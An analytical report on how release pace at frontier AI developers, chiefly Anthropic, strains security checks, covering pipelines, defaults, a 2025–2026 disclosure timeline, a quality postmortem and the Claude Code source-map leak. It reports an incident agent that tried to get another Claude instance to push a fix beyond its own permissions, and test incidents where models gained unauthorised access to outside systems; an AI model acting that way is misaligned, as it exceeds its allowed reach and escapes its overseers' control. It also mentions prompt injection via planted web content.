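# Release Pressure and Security Engineering at Frontier AI Developers

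## How AI developers ship software and where security settings come in

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. They also write a lot of ordinary software, including apps, coding tools, websites, and the internal systems they use for training and testing. They release new versions often (how often is called their release cadence) while competing with one another and growing very fast.

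In 2025 and 2026, several AI developers disclosed that they had accidentally exposed source code, unpublished drafts or test systems. Many of the errors behind these exposures were small, such as a wrong setting, a missed manual step, or a warning that staff saw but did not act on. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting that exposes or weakens a system, and configuration discipline is the habit of setting, checking and rechecking such settings every time something changes. People disagree about whether frequent releases weaken that discipline. Judging this requires knowing where in the development and release process the settings are made.

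### From an edit to a release

The release pipeline is the sequence of automatic and manual steps that turns programmers' source code into something users can download or use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its pipeline in enough detail to follow a single change through it. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, is the main account. It is a company's description of its own controls, and it mentions products launched in mid-2026, so it describes a later state of the pipeline than the one behind that spring's disclosures.

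Suppose the change adds a small feature to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with AI help. Before anyone writes code, the team can submit the design to an automated security review, and if Claude rates the launch as low-risk, the team may approve its own project. Then an engineer or an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) makes the edit. Clinton puts Claude's share of merged code at about 80%. The work happens on a remote virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, where a security setting controls which requests the machine can send to the internet or other networks. Anthropic uses an allowlist, which names the few outside destinations the machine may contact. If an agent reads a web page with a malicious instruction planted in it, the agent still cannot send the company's code to an arbitrary address. Loosening the allowlist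 would remove that protection, even if the product's code stayed the same.

Next, the author opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the shared code. Several AI reviewers examine it, each looking for a narrow class of problem. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company runs such a system on nearly every pull request. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview with two of the tool's makers, describes how Anthropic ranks parts of the code by risk to decide whether a person must also approve a change. A "code owner" must approve every change to the most critical parts, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. AI reviewers alone may clear changes to the outer layers of the product, so if someone ranks a file's risk too low, changes to it can be merged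 without human review.

Automated tests run at the same stage, in a process engineers call continuous integration. Servers fetch the proposed code, run it and report failures. Some tests enforce rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another user's data. The servers often hold credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to other systems), so a further setting controls whether code from an outsider's proposal may run where it could reach them. VentureBeat (2026) reported that attackers exploited a wrong setting of this kind at the open-source project TanStack in May 2026. The checks at this stage catch a good deal. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that draw substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Clinton also estimates that the present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai,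 the company's chat site.

After the merge, the pipeline builds the product. For a program like Claude Code, the build step compresses many readable source files into compact ones that run the same way but are very hard for a person to read. It can also produce a source map, a debugging file that lets engineers turn the compressed code back into readable source. A packaging tool then gathers the files into one archive for a package registry, a public store where developers download software packages. The registry for JavaScript, the language of much web software, is npm. According to npm's *Publishing what you mean to publish*, the publish command bundles the files in the current folder, and several settings files determine which ones to leave out. The resulting archive can contain files that reviewers never saw in a pull request.

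New software goes through trial runs before its public release. Anthropic keeps a staging environment, a private copy of the live service, where outside testers attack major launches. Employees are also early users. The technical publisher O'Reilly reports that the Claude Code team ships new versions to internal users many times a day, and the team told Willison that it releases a feature publicly only after enough colleagues have kept using it. During these internal trials, access rules limit the feature to staff.

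The last step, publication, may take only a single command or click, and its settings can expose material to the most people. They determine whether a package is public or private, whether a cloud storage folder is open to employees or to anyone who has its address, and whether a draft announcement stays unpublished.

Permissions still matter after software goes live. When an alarm goes off at Anthropic, an AI agent investigates. It can read the live system's logs, write documents and post messages in company channels, but it cannot deploy a fix. According to Clinton, after a model upgrade this agent messaged another Claude instance that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the request. Each permission was correct on its own, but together they gave the agent more reach than anyone had planned.

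### What a developer has to protect

AI developers usually guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, more closely than anything else they own. In a 2024 report on securing weights, RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, because a thief who holds them can run the model almost without restraint. Weights are discrete digital files, so a company can make them easier to defend by keeping them on a few secured servers.

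Source code and research know-how are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer's methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and that a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can pass one on. These methods are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. The same researchers set out five levels of protection, each matched to attackers of a given strength, and accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

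Customer data includes the conversations and files that people entrust to the service. Unreleased plans include model names, launch dates and draft announcements. Research computers are the clusters a company uses to train models and run experiments. Evaluation environments are the computers it uses to test a model. They should have no connection to the outside world when the test is dangerous, such as a test of hacking skill.

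Anthropic's public statements give some idea of how one company ranks the assets it protects. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap defines its security goal as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, and its broadest hardening project mainly targets attempts to compromise weights and training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic concedes in the same post that this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms run for it. The disclosures of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern code, drafts and test systems, which are less guarded.

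### Kinds of security failure, and the word "breach"

Press coverage tends to run four different things together.

- A misconfiguration is a wrong setting in a system whose code may be sound. Example: someone shares a family photo album with "anyone who has the link" instead of with relatives only.
- A software vulnerability is a flaw in the code itself. Example: changing one digit in a shop's web address brings up a stranger's order.
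- An intrusion is entry without permission. Example: a thief logs in to a mailbox with a stolen password.
- An accidental disclosure is the release of private material by its own keeper. Example: a clerk emails the salary list to the whole office.

Misconfigurations and vulnerabilities are weaknesses that can go unexploited for years, while intrusions and disclosures are events that such weaknesses often make possible. Misconfiguration is common well beyond AI. It ranks second on the 2025 list of web security risks from OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project (Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized*). Typical cases are unchanged default passwords and cloud storage left open (eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*). Thailand's national computer emergency team saw the new list as a shift from traditional coding errors towards failures of configuration and of the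 software supply chain (ThaiCERT's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems* (2025)).

Companies and their critics disagree about which of these events count as breaches. When Claude Code's source code became public in March 2026, Anthropic blamed a person's mistake in packaging the release and denied that it was a security breach (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The company said no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Nolan that large companies usually run code through several checks before releasing it, and that Anthropic did not seem to have this process in place. Paz suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied.

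Much of this dispute is about what counts as a breach. Anthropic's wording is accurate if a breach requires an intruder, since nobody broke in. Critics who care whether a control failed and let confidential material out will still call it a breach, and the absence of an intruder has no bearing on whether the controls were good enough. The denial that anyone took a shortcut is not very reassuring either, because it means the code got out with the normal safeguards in place.

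The right label can also depend on whose system is being described. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* calls the events "breaches" in its headline but attributes them to weak configuration in test environments. An open connection is a misconfiguration for the firm running the test, but if an AI model uses it to enter someone else's computer, that computer's owner has experienced an intrusion.

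Even when everyone agrees that attackers got in, people still dispute how to describe the breach. After the TanStack attack reached OpenAI, the company reported that the attackers had taken limited credential material from some of its internal code repositories, according to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. One critic quoted by VentureBeat found it odd to speak of "limited impact" while replacing the certificates that prove OpenAI's software is genuine.

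### Why defaults matter

A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. If a system is open by default, forgetting to close it exposes something, whereas forgetting to open a system that is closed by default blocks something that should work, which someone soon complains about.

Both kinds of default exist in npm. A package can carry a "files" list that names what goes into the archive. If the author leaves the list out, npm includes everything except a few special files that it always ignores, according to its *package.json* documentation. By contrast, a package whose name begins with its owner's prefix is private by default, and the publisher must add a flag to the publish command to make it public, according to npm's *About scopes* page. Packages without a prefix are always public.

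If a build starts producing a new debugging file, and the project has no "files" list and no rule to exclude it, the file goes out with the next release. The program still works, so no test fails and no user complains, and the error can last until an outsider opens the archive. If the project has a strict list and an engineer forgets to add a file the program needs, the program breaks on the first trial installation, and the repair takes minutes.

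The difference grows with the number of releases. If the chance of forgetting an exclusion is *p* in each release, and nothing else catches the mistake, the chance of at least one exposure in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a modest figure chosen for illustration, the chance over 500 releases is about 39%. Under a closed default, forgetting to list a file breaks the package instead of exposing files.

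Closed defaults also have drawbacks and gaps. A blocked connection can take down a service that people rely on. People who tire of fixing these failures may open far more than they need, and a "files" list that names a whole output folder will still ship whatever the build puts there. A closed default also does not protect against someone who deliberately opens the wrong thing, believing it is the right one.

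Developers have nonetheless been moving in this direction. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. It also asked outside evaluators to run hacking tests without internet access unless a test requires it, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The commentator Alderson inferred from the change that the clusters had lacked good outbound controls until then. This is plausible, though Anthropic did not describe the earlier setup.

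### Disclosures from February 2025 to August 2026

The table covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and one firm that supplies them. The date of OpenAI's July disclosure comes from a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The size of the March 2026 code release comes from Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

| Date | What became known | Source |
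|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An early version of Claude Code exposed its source code. | Nolan |
| 24–27 March 2026 | Mercor, which supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, lost four terabytes of data. | VentureBeat |
| Late March 2026 | Close to 3,000 Anthropic files were publicly available, among them a draft post about an unreleased model. | Nolan |
| 31 March 2026 | A Claude Code release exposed about 500,000 lines of source code. | Axios |
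| Mid-May 2026 | OpenAI confirmed that attackers had compromised two employees' devices. | VentureBeat |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. | Office of Rep. Casar; eSecurity Planet |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. | Anthropic |
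| 4 August 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Press reports described a similar test incident with a Meta model. | eSecurity Planet |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which records an alert on 27 June. | Alderson |

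## Why releases come so fast and how checking falls behind

Nine of the ten disclosures in the table above fell between late March and late August 2026. Frontier developers also released models faster that year than in any previous year. The overlap is a reason to look at the pace of releases and how it affects the checks on each one, though it proves nothing by itself.

### How fast developers release

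The table counts the days between releases of main versions, leaving out smaller models and variants. The release dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

| Developer | Models and release dates | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (7 August 2025), GPT-5.1 (13 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026), GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 |
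| Anthropic, Opus models only | Opus 4 (22 May 2025), 4.1 (5 August), 4.5 (24 November), 4.6 (5 February 2026), 4.7 (16 April), 4.8 (28 May) | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 June 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 154, 93 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (1 December 2025), V4 Pro (24 April 2026) | 144 |

The result depends on which models are counted. Anthropic released five models, including those outside its Opus line, between 5 February and 9 June 2026, or one every 31 days on average. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) reports a similar figure from a different list of models. By that count, Anthropic's average gap between major models fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35 over the same periods.

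Across seven developers, a new flagship model appeared every 8 days in the first half of 2026, but Segreto warns that this mostly reflects the number of companies now competing. Not every developer sped up. Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026, and Meta went about a year between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026.

Products change far more often than models do. In *Claude Code Release Pulse*, Alejandro AR (2026) counted 385 versions in Claude Code's official changelog between 2 April 2025 and 3 September 2026. Anthropic published them on 258 separate days, or about every second day. The changelog has 27 versions with 56 entries for April 2025, and 28 versions with 735 entries for August 2026, so the number of versions per month barely changed while their contents grew greatly. However, 17 of the April versions carry the date on which Anthropic first filled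 the changelog. The real number of releases that month was probably lower, so the pace may have risen more than these counts show.

The pace has held since then. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 2.1.335 by 3 December, 75 version numbers after the last one in that count. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists seven releases from 30 October to 10 November, and several entries change permissions. On 31 October, Anthropic removed the approval prompt that appeared before Claude Code applied settings fetched from Anthropic's servers for business accounts. On 9 November, it let add-ons written by Claude turn on without user approval in two of the tool's modes. A customer's security staff may have to review each such change, and a new version arrives every day or two.

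Revenue has grown just as steeply. Anthropic's run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion in February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). By August it had reportedly passed $65 billion, against $40 billion for OpenAI, though Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cautions that the two companies may not measure revenue the same way. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's run rate at $80 billion in October. Anthropic's booked revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to the company's stock market filing, cited in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

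Figures on users are scarcer. Anthropic says Claude Code's weekly active users doubled in roughly the first six weeks of 2026. Amplifying, a site that ranks coding agents, puts weekly demand for Claude Code on npm at about nine million, after adjusting the raw download count. So anything Anthropic includes in a release by mistake can reach many computers before anyone notices.

### What drives the pace

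A rival's launch can end a developer's lead within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after March 2023, and the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models has eight entries from GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, an average of one new record every 44 days. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, with almost identical scores.

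Falling behind rivals seems to cost a developer money quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. A launch date also sets the deadline for a lot of other engineering work. Anthropic retunes Claude Code for each new model in the weeks before release, so new instructions and product changes tend to go out together on launch day.

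Customers can also leave easily. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor, ordinary software companies keep roughly 90% of their customers after five months, while individual AI models keep between the high single digits and about 40%. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because someone who moves from one OpenAI model to the next counts as a lost customer for the older model. But businesses do shop around. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, calls the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists the volatility of Anthropic's large customers among the risks to its stability. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters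 of 2026, according to Nolan.

When customers can leave this easily, complaints about speed or price become urgent. Engineers have to respond with changes, and someone has to check those changes too.

Investors add to the pressure indirectly. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. The cover page of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and that a trust with no financial stake will choose most of the board. Outside shareholders will not be able to vote for a faster schedule, but they can still sell their shares. They also now see growth figures every quarter, including the drop from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

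Anthropic's spending plans probably matter more than any shareholder. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is around thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter level, so the plan only works if revenue keeps growing fast. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September and could afford many more security engineers, but a larger budget does not add time between finishing a product and launching it.

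Computing capacity is harder to get than money. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year deals. Because capacity is scarce, engineers have to find ways to serve the same customers with less computing, and each saving means another change to a live product. Thorough testing also uses computing, so it competes with paying customers for the same machines.

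AI agents have removed the old limit on the pace of releases, which was how fast people could write code. Before Claude Code's launch in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September 2026 the share exceeded 90%, Amplifying reports, citing the stock market filing. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that the time between having an idea and building it, once six to twelve months, was now "maybe even a week". Claude Tag, an assistant that works inside the company's Slack channels, now lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests.

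In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. But eight times as many lines still means eight times as much for reviewers to read, even if the code is only four times as useful.

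The extra output includes repairs. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A company with such tools can fix old mistakes as well as make new ones, so whether a higher volume of changes is bad depends on whether checking keeps up.

### Less time for outside testers

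Specialist outside firms do some of that checking. Developers give them early access to a model before launch so that they can look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking. In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems, some of these testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with each model, in some cases "just days instead of weeks" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

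They also complained about access. A tester often gets a single connection to the model, shares it with other testers and soon hits a cap on the number of requests. A thorough test that needs thousands of long runs may not fit into the days available. Models that are harder to test need larger tests, which require more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test using unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy the flaws on a market where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and foreign governments bid against it.

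Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, attributed the short testing windows and limited access to the fact that developers let outsiders in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. Testers who depend on a developer for access to its next model will find it hard to insist on more time with the current one.

Axios does not report how many testers described shorter windows, which developers they meant or how long the windows used to be, and testers have an interest in asking for more time. Their complaints also concern checks on what a model can do, and an outside tester with a capped connection to a model would not have noticed an open storage folder. The testimony is still useful because it describes what happens to a check when the launch date stays fixed and everything before it runs late.

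Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks safeguards applied just before launch come too late, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since it happened during a test rather than after a release. If Hobbhahn is right, a longer pause before launch would not prevent mistakes in the test environment, so developers would have to check its settings before the first test.

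### From writing code to checking it

Faster coding has moved the bottleneck inside the companies to later stages of the release pipeline. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, described this shift at Anthropic at a conference in June 2026. Writing code used to be the slow part. Once Claude did the writing, proposed changes piled up waiting for people to review them. Anthropic then built a team of Claude reviewers, which Cherny said catches "pretty much every bug" but uses a lot of computing power. The next bottleneck was keeping the growing body of code maintainable and secure. Anthropic now runs automatic routines that tidy the code and scans for vulnerabilities on a rolling schedule.

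Cherny's advice was to find the bottleneck and solve it. This works well for delays, because everyone can see a queue. Security gaps are much harder to see, because when nobody rechecks a setting, no work piles up and no colleague asks when it will be done. A team that always works on the most visible delay may therefore get to the unchecked settings last, and security does come last in Cherny's account.

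People are also gradually withdrawing from review. Lichtenberg reported in June that a human still approves changes after Claude has reviewed them, but by July this was no longer true for the outer layers of Claude Code. Wu told Willison that the transition took more than six months. The team first had people review everything, then stopped human review for groups of files where the automated reviewer had been catching every problem. After each incident, the team adds the change that caused it to the reviewer's test cases. This approach is careful, but it makes the reviewer best at catching errors that have already happened.

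Anthropic's guide for customers, *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, says that companies size their security teams for the amount of code that people can write. When agents multiply the output, "either the review queue builds or code ships under-reviewed". A team cannot tolerate the queue for long. If reviewers can handle 50 changes a day and 60 arrive, after twenty working days the backlog reaches 200 finished changes that developers want to ship. The team can hire more reviewers, automate more of the work, or spend less time on each change. The last is the most likely to happen by accident because it is the only one that requires no decision from anyone.

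Data from other companies suggest that review and testing have indeed become the tight spot:

- CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, analysed more than 28 million test runs for its 2026 report. Average activity rose 59% in a year. For the median team, work on unfinished features grew 15%, while activity on the main branch, the version meant for release, fell 7% (Hyrax's *CI throughput up 59%, main-branch success at 70.8%* (2026)).
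- Most of the growth at CircleCI's customers came from the top 5% of teams, which were already good at delivering software. The others struggled to move code from feature branches into production (Powell, in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*).
- Opsera, another software vendor, drew on data from more than 250,000 developers and found that AI-generated pull requests wait 4.6 times longer (code-board, in *Code Review Is Now the Bottleneck*).

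All of these companies sell tools that promise to relieve the bottleneck, so they have a reason to find one. The figures also describe ordinary software teams, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI probably resemble CircleCI's top 5% more than its median customer, and they have better automated reviewers than almost anyone. A long wait at least means somebody still intends to look at the change. It would be worse if output rose sharply without longer waits or better tools, and none of these measurements would show that. Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* summarises a broader survey by the research programme DORA, in which greater use of AI went together with both faster delivery and more failed changes.

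### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem, or written account of what went wrong and why. The problems it describes affected the product's quality, but no data leaked and nobody broke in. It is useful here because it documents, check by check, how a bad change got past a well-equipped team. It also covers the same weeks in which Anthropic exposed its draft files and Claude Code's source code.

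For weeks users had complained that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate causes.

| Change | Shipped | Undone or fixed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Cheaper, faster restarts |
| A word limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Shorter answers |

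Anthropic lowered the default deliberately, because at the high setting Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed that the medium setting gave slightly worse results much faster, so Anthropic made it the default and told users how to change it. After users complained, Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium.

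The word limit capped Claude's final responses at 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no drop in the evaluations it ran, and shipped it on the same day as Claude Opus 4.7. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

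The most instructive of the three was a bug in how Claude Code cleared old reasoning. Every time a user sends a message, Claude Code sends the earlier conversation to the model again, including Claude's reasoning about why it made each edit. To save time and money, Anthropic keeps a processed copy of the conversation in a temporary cache. If the user is idle for long enough, the cache drops the copy and the next message costs the full amount to process. To reduce that cost, Anthropic's engineers decided that Claude Code could discard the old reasoning once when a session had been idle for over an hour.

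The code also discarded it on every later turn. Claude carried on working but kept losing the record of its reasons for what it was doing, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also meant that the cached copy no longer matched the conversation, so later requests missed the cache, and a change meant to save computing probably used more of it. Anthropic believes the cache misses explain why some customers ran through their usage limits so quickly.

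The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), further automated verification, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. The reasons differ from check to check:

- **Code review.** The fault lay where three systems meet: the part of Claude Code that manages the conversation, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. Anthropic later gave the change to its automated reviewer again, together with the other code repositories needed to understand it. Running on Opus 4.7, the reviewer found the bug. On Opus 4.6 it did not.
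- **Tests.** The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left alone for more than an hour. Anthropic calls this a corner case, although leaving a program open over lunch is hardly unusual.
- **Staff use.** Many employees were running a version meant for trying out new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change to the way Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public version.

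User reports should have been the last safeguard, but the three problems affected different people on different dates, and Anthropic at first took the reports for ordinary complaints. It began investigating in early March, and finding and confirming the cause of the caching bug took more than a week. Some users investigated for themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first.

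Engineers had trouble telling which change caused which symptom because three changes overlapped within six weeks while unrelated experiments were running. Slower releases would have made the diagnosis easier, but they might not have stopped the caching bug from shipping. A reviewer with more time but access to only one of the relevant repositories could still have missed it.

Anthropic promised changes that address most of these failures. More employees would use the exact version customers get, and the automated reviewer would have access to more repositories. Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers would limit instructions meant for one model to that model. Anthropic would add a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout for any change that might make Claude less capable, but other risky changes would have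 no waiting period.

A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had cleared idle sessions to cut costs and was using "latency" as an excuse. The postmortem mentions reducing the cost to users of resuming a session, and Anthropic told Fortune that computing was a constraint across the industry, so cost played some part. Another user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, which, if true, means the correction also needed checking.

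A security error such as an extra debugging file in a release doesn't draw the kind of complaints seen in this case, where thousands of users could tell that something was wrong and many of them reported it.

### A simple model of escaped errors

A small formula helps to separate the effect of speed from the effect of checking:

escaped errors = changes × chance of an error per change × share of errors not caught

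The numbers below are illustrative. They do not come from any company. In each case, 0.2% of changes contain a serious error.

| Changes per month | Share of errors not caught | Escaped errors per month | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.1 | ten months |
| 4,000 | 10% | 0.8 | five weeks |
| 4,000 | 1% | 0.08 | year |

If a team makes four times as many changes and its overloaded reviewers miss twice as large a share of the errors, eight times as many errors get through. With much better checks, the same team making four times as many changes lets through slightly fewer errors than it did at the start. To let through exactly the same number, it would have to cut the share it misses from 5% to 1.25%. In general, to keep the number of missed errors constant, a team has to reduce the share it misses by the same factor as it increases its changes.

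If a new check stops a third of the errors that used to escape, roughly what Anthropic estimated for automated review on claude.ai, it can keep the number of escaped errors from rising only until the company makes 1.5 times as many changes. A company that quadruples its changes has to stop a much larger share of those errors. But lines of code are not the same as changes, and most changes never touch a security setting, so Anthropic's eightfold rise in code does not mean an eightfold rise in dangerous mistakes.

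The chance that a change contains an error can also shift. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If it keeps improving, a team could ship more changes and let through fewer errors without changing its reviews. Better code helps less with mistakes made outside the code, such as a person choosing the wrong option in a publishing tool.

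The share of errors that every check misses is the hardest to estimate, because checks tend to fail together. Suppose a team has six checks, each of which misses one error in five. If the checks failed independently, only one error in about 15,600 would get past all six. Anthropic's caching bug got past human review, automated review, two kinds of tests, automated verification and staff use, because several of these checks had the same blind spots. They covered too little of the surrounding code and included no session left idle for an hour. A seventh check with those blind spots would have missed the bug too. Reviewers can miss exposed files for a similar reason, because they read the source code while customers download the finished package.

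## How Claude Code's source code was published twice

On 31 March 2026, the newest version of Claude Code on npm included a source map, which let anyone who downloaded the package read the program's source code. Anthropic had made the same mistake with an early version in February 2025 and withdrawn that package. By the second leak, Claude Code had far more users and contained much more unreleased work.

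### How a source map gives code away

Claude Code consists of about 1,900 files of TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Before a release, Anthropic runs them through the bundler in Bun, a set of JavaScript tools that the company owns. According to Bun's documentation, the bundler starts from one file, follows the references to all the others, translates them into plain JavaScript and joins them together. It can also compress the result by removing spaces and shortening names, so that a function called *calculateRefund* might become *a*.

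The bundler can also delete code that will never run. Anthropic puts unfinished features behind switches called feature flags. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (AkitaOnRails, 2026) describes how the build turns these switches off in the public version and removes the code behind them. Customers therefore get a program without its comments, original names or unreleased features.

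A source map records which original file and line each piece of the bundle came from. If a customer's copy crashes at line 1, column 48,210, an engineer can use the map to find the matching line in the original code. Many maps also store the complete text of every original file, in a field called *sourcesContent*. Anyone with such a map can recover the original files with a short script, including the comments, the names, and code that the bundler had removed from the public version.

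### The release of version 2.1.88

The faulty version was 2.1.88. VentureBeat reported that it went live early on 31 March, while the newsletter article *Inside Claude Code* gives the date as 30 March. Time zones could explain the discrepancy. The package contained a 59.8-megabyte source map. By 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, the security researcher Chaofan Shou had posted the discovery on X with a link to an archive of the code.

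Accounts differ on where the readable source code was. *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports that the map itself contained all of it, about 512,000 lines. Axios reported that the map pointed to a zip archive of the source in Anthropic's own cloud storage. Both may be true. If outsiders could download the archive, Anthropic had also misconfigured the storage, and removing the map from npm would not have fixed that. Anthropic's public statement mentions only the packaging.

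Copies spread within hours on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reported that one early copy soon had 1,900 forks, which are copies made under other users' accounts. WeAreDevelopers cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of more than 41,000 forks by the time Anthropic pulled the package.

Anthropic may also have needed two attempts to withdraw the version. Commenters on the forum Hacker News noticed that Anthropic had marked it as "deprecated", according to a summary of their discussion, *Claude Code's source code has been leaked via a map file*. That label warns users away from a version but leaves it available to download. To remove a version, the publisher has to "unpublish" it, which Anthropic did with the affected packages, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source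 Map File*.

Anthropic also sent GitHub a copyright notice saying that all or most forks of one repository infringed its rights. GitHub took down the whole network of 8,100 repositories. The next day Anthropic asked GitHub to restore all but 97 of them, so about 99% of the removals had been unnecessary.

By then some developers had started rewriting the program in other languages. Copyright protects a program's text but not the idea of how it works, so rewrites are harder to remove than copies. The best-known rewrite, Claw-Code, had more than 100,000 forks by 2 April. Its developers present it as independent, but AkitaOnRails points out that they acknowledge having studied the exposed code.

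### What competitors and attackers gained

Some developers thought the exposure had changed little, because outsiders could already read the compressed program. One commenter quoted by InfoQ wrote, "Anyone who really wanted that already had it." *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself* (Zechner, 2025) provides good evidence for part of this view. Published in September 2025, it showed how to unpack Claude Code, disable its protection against debugging and change one of its commands.

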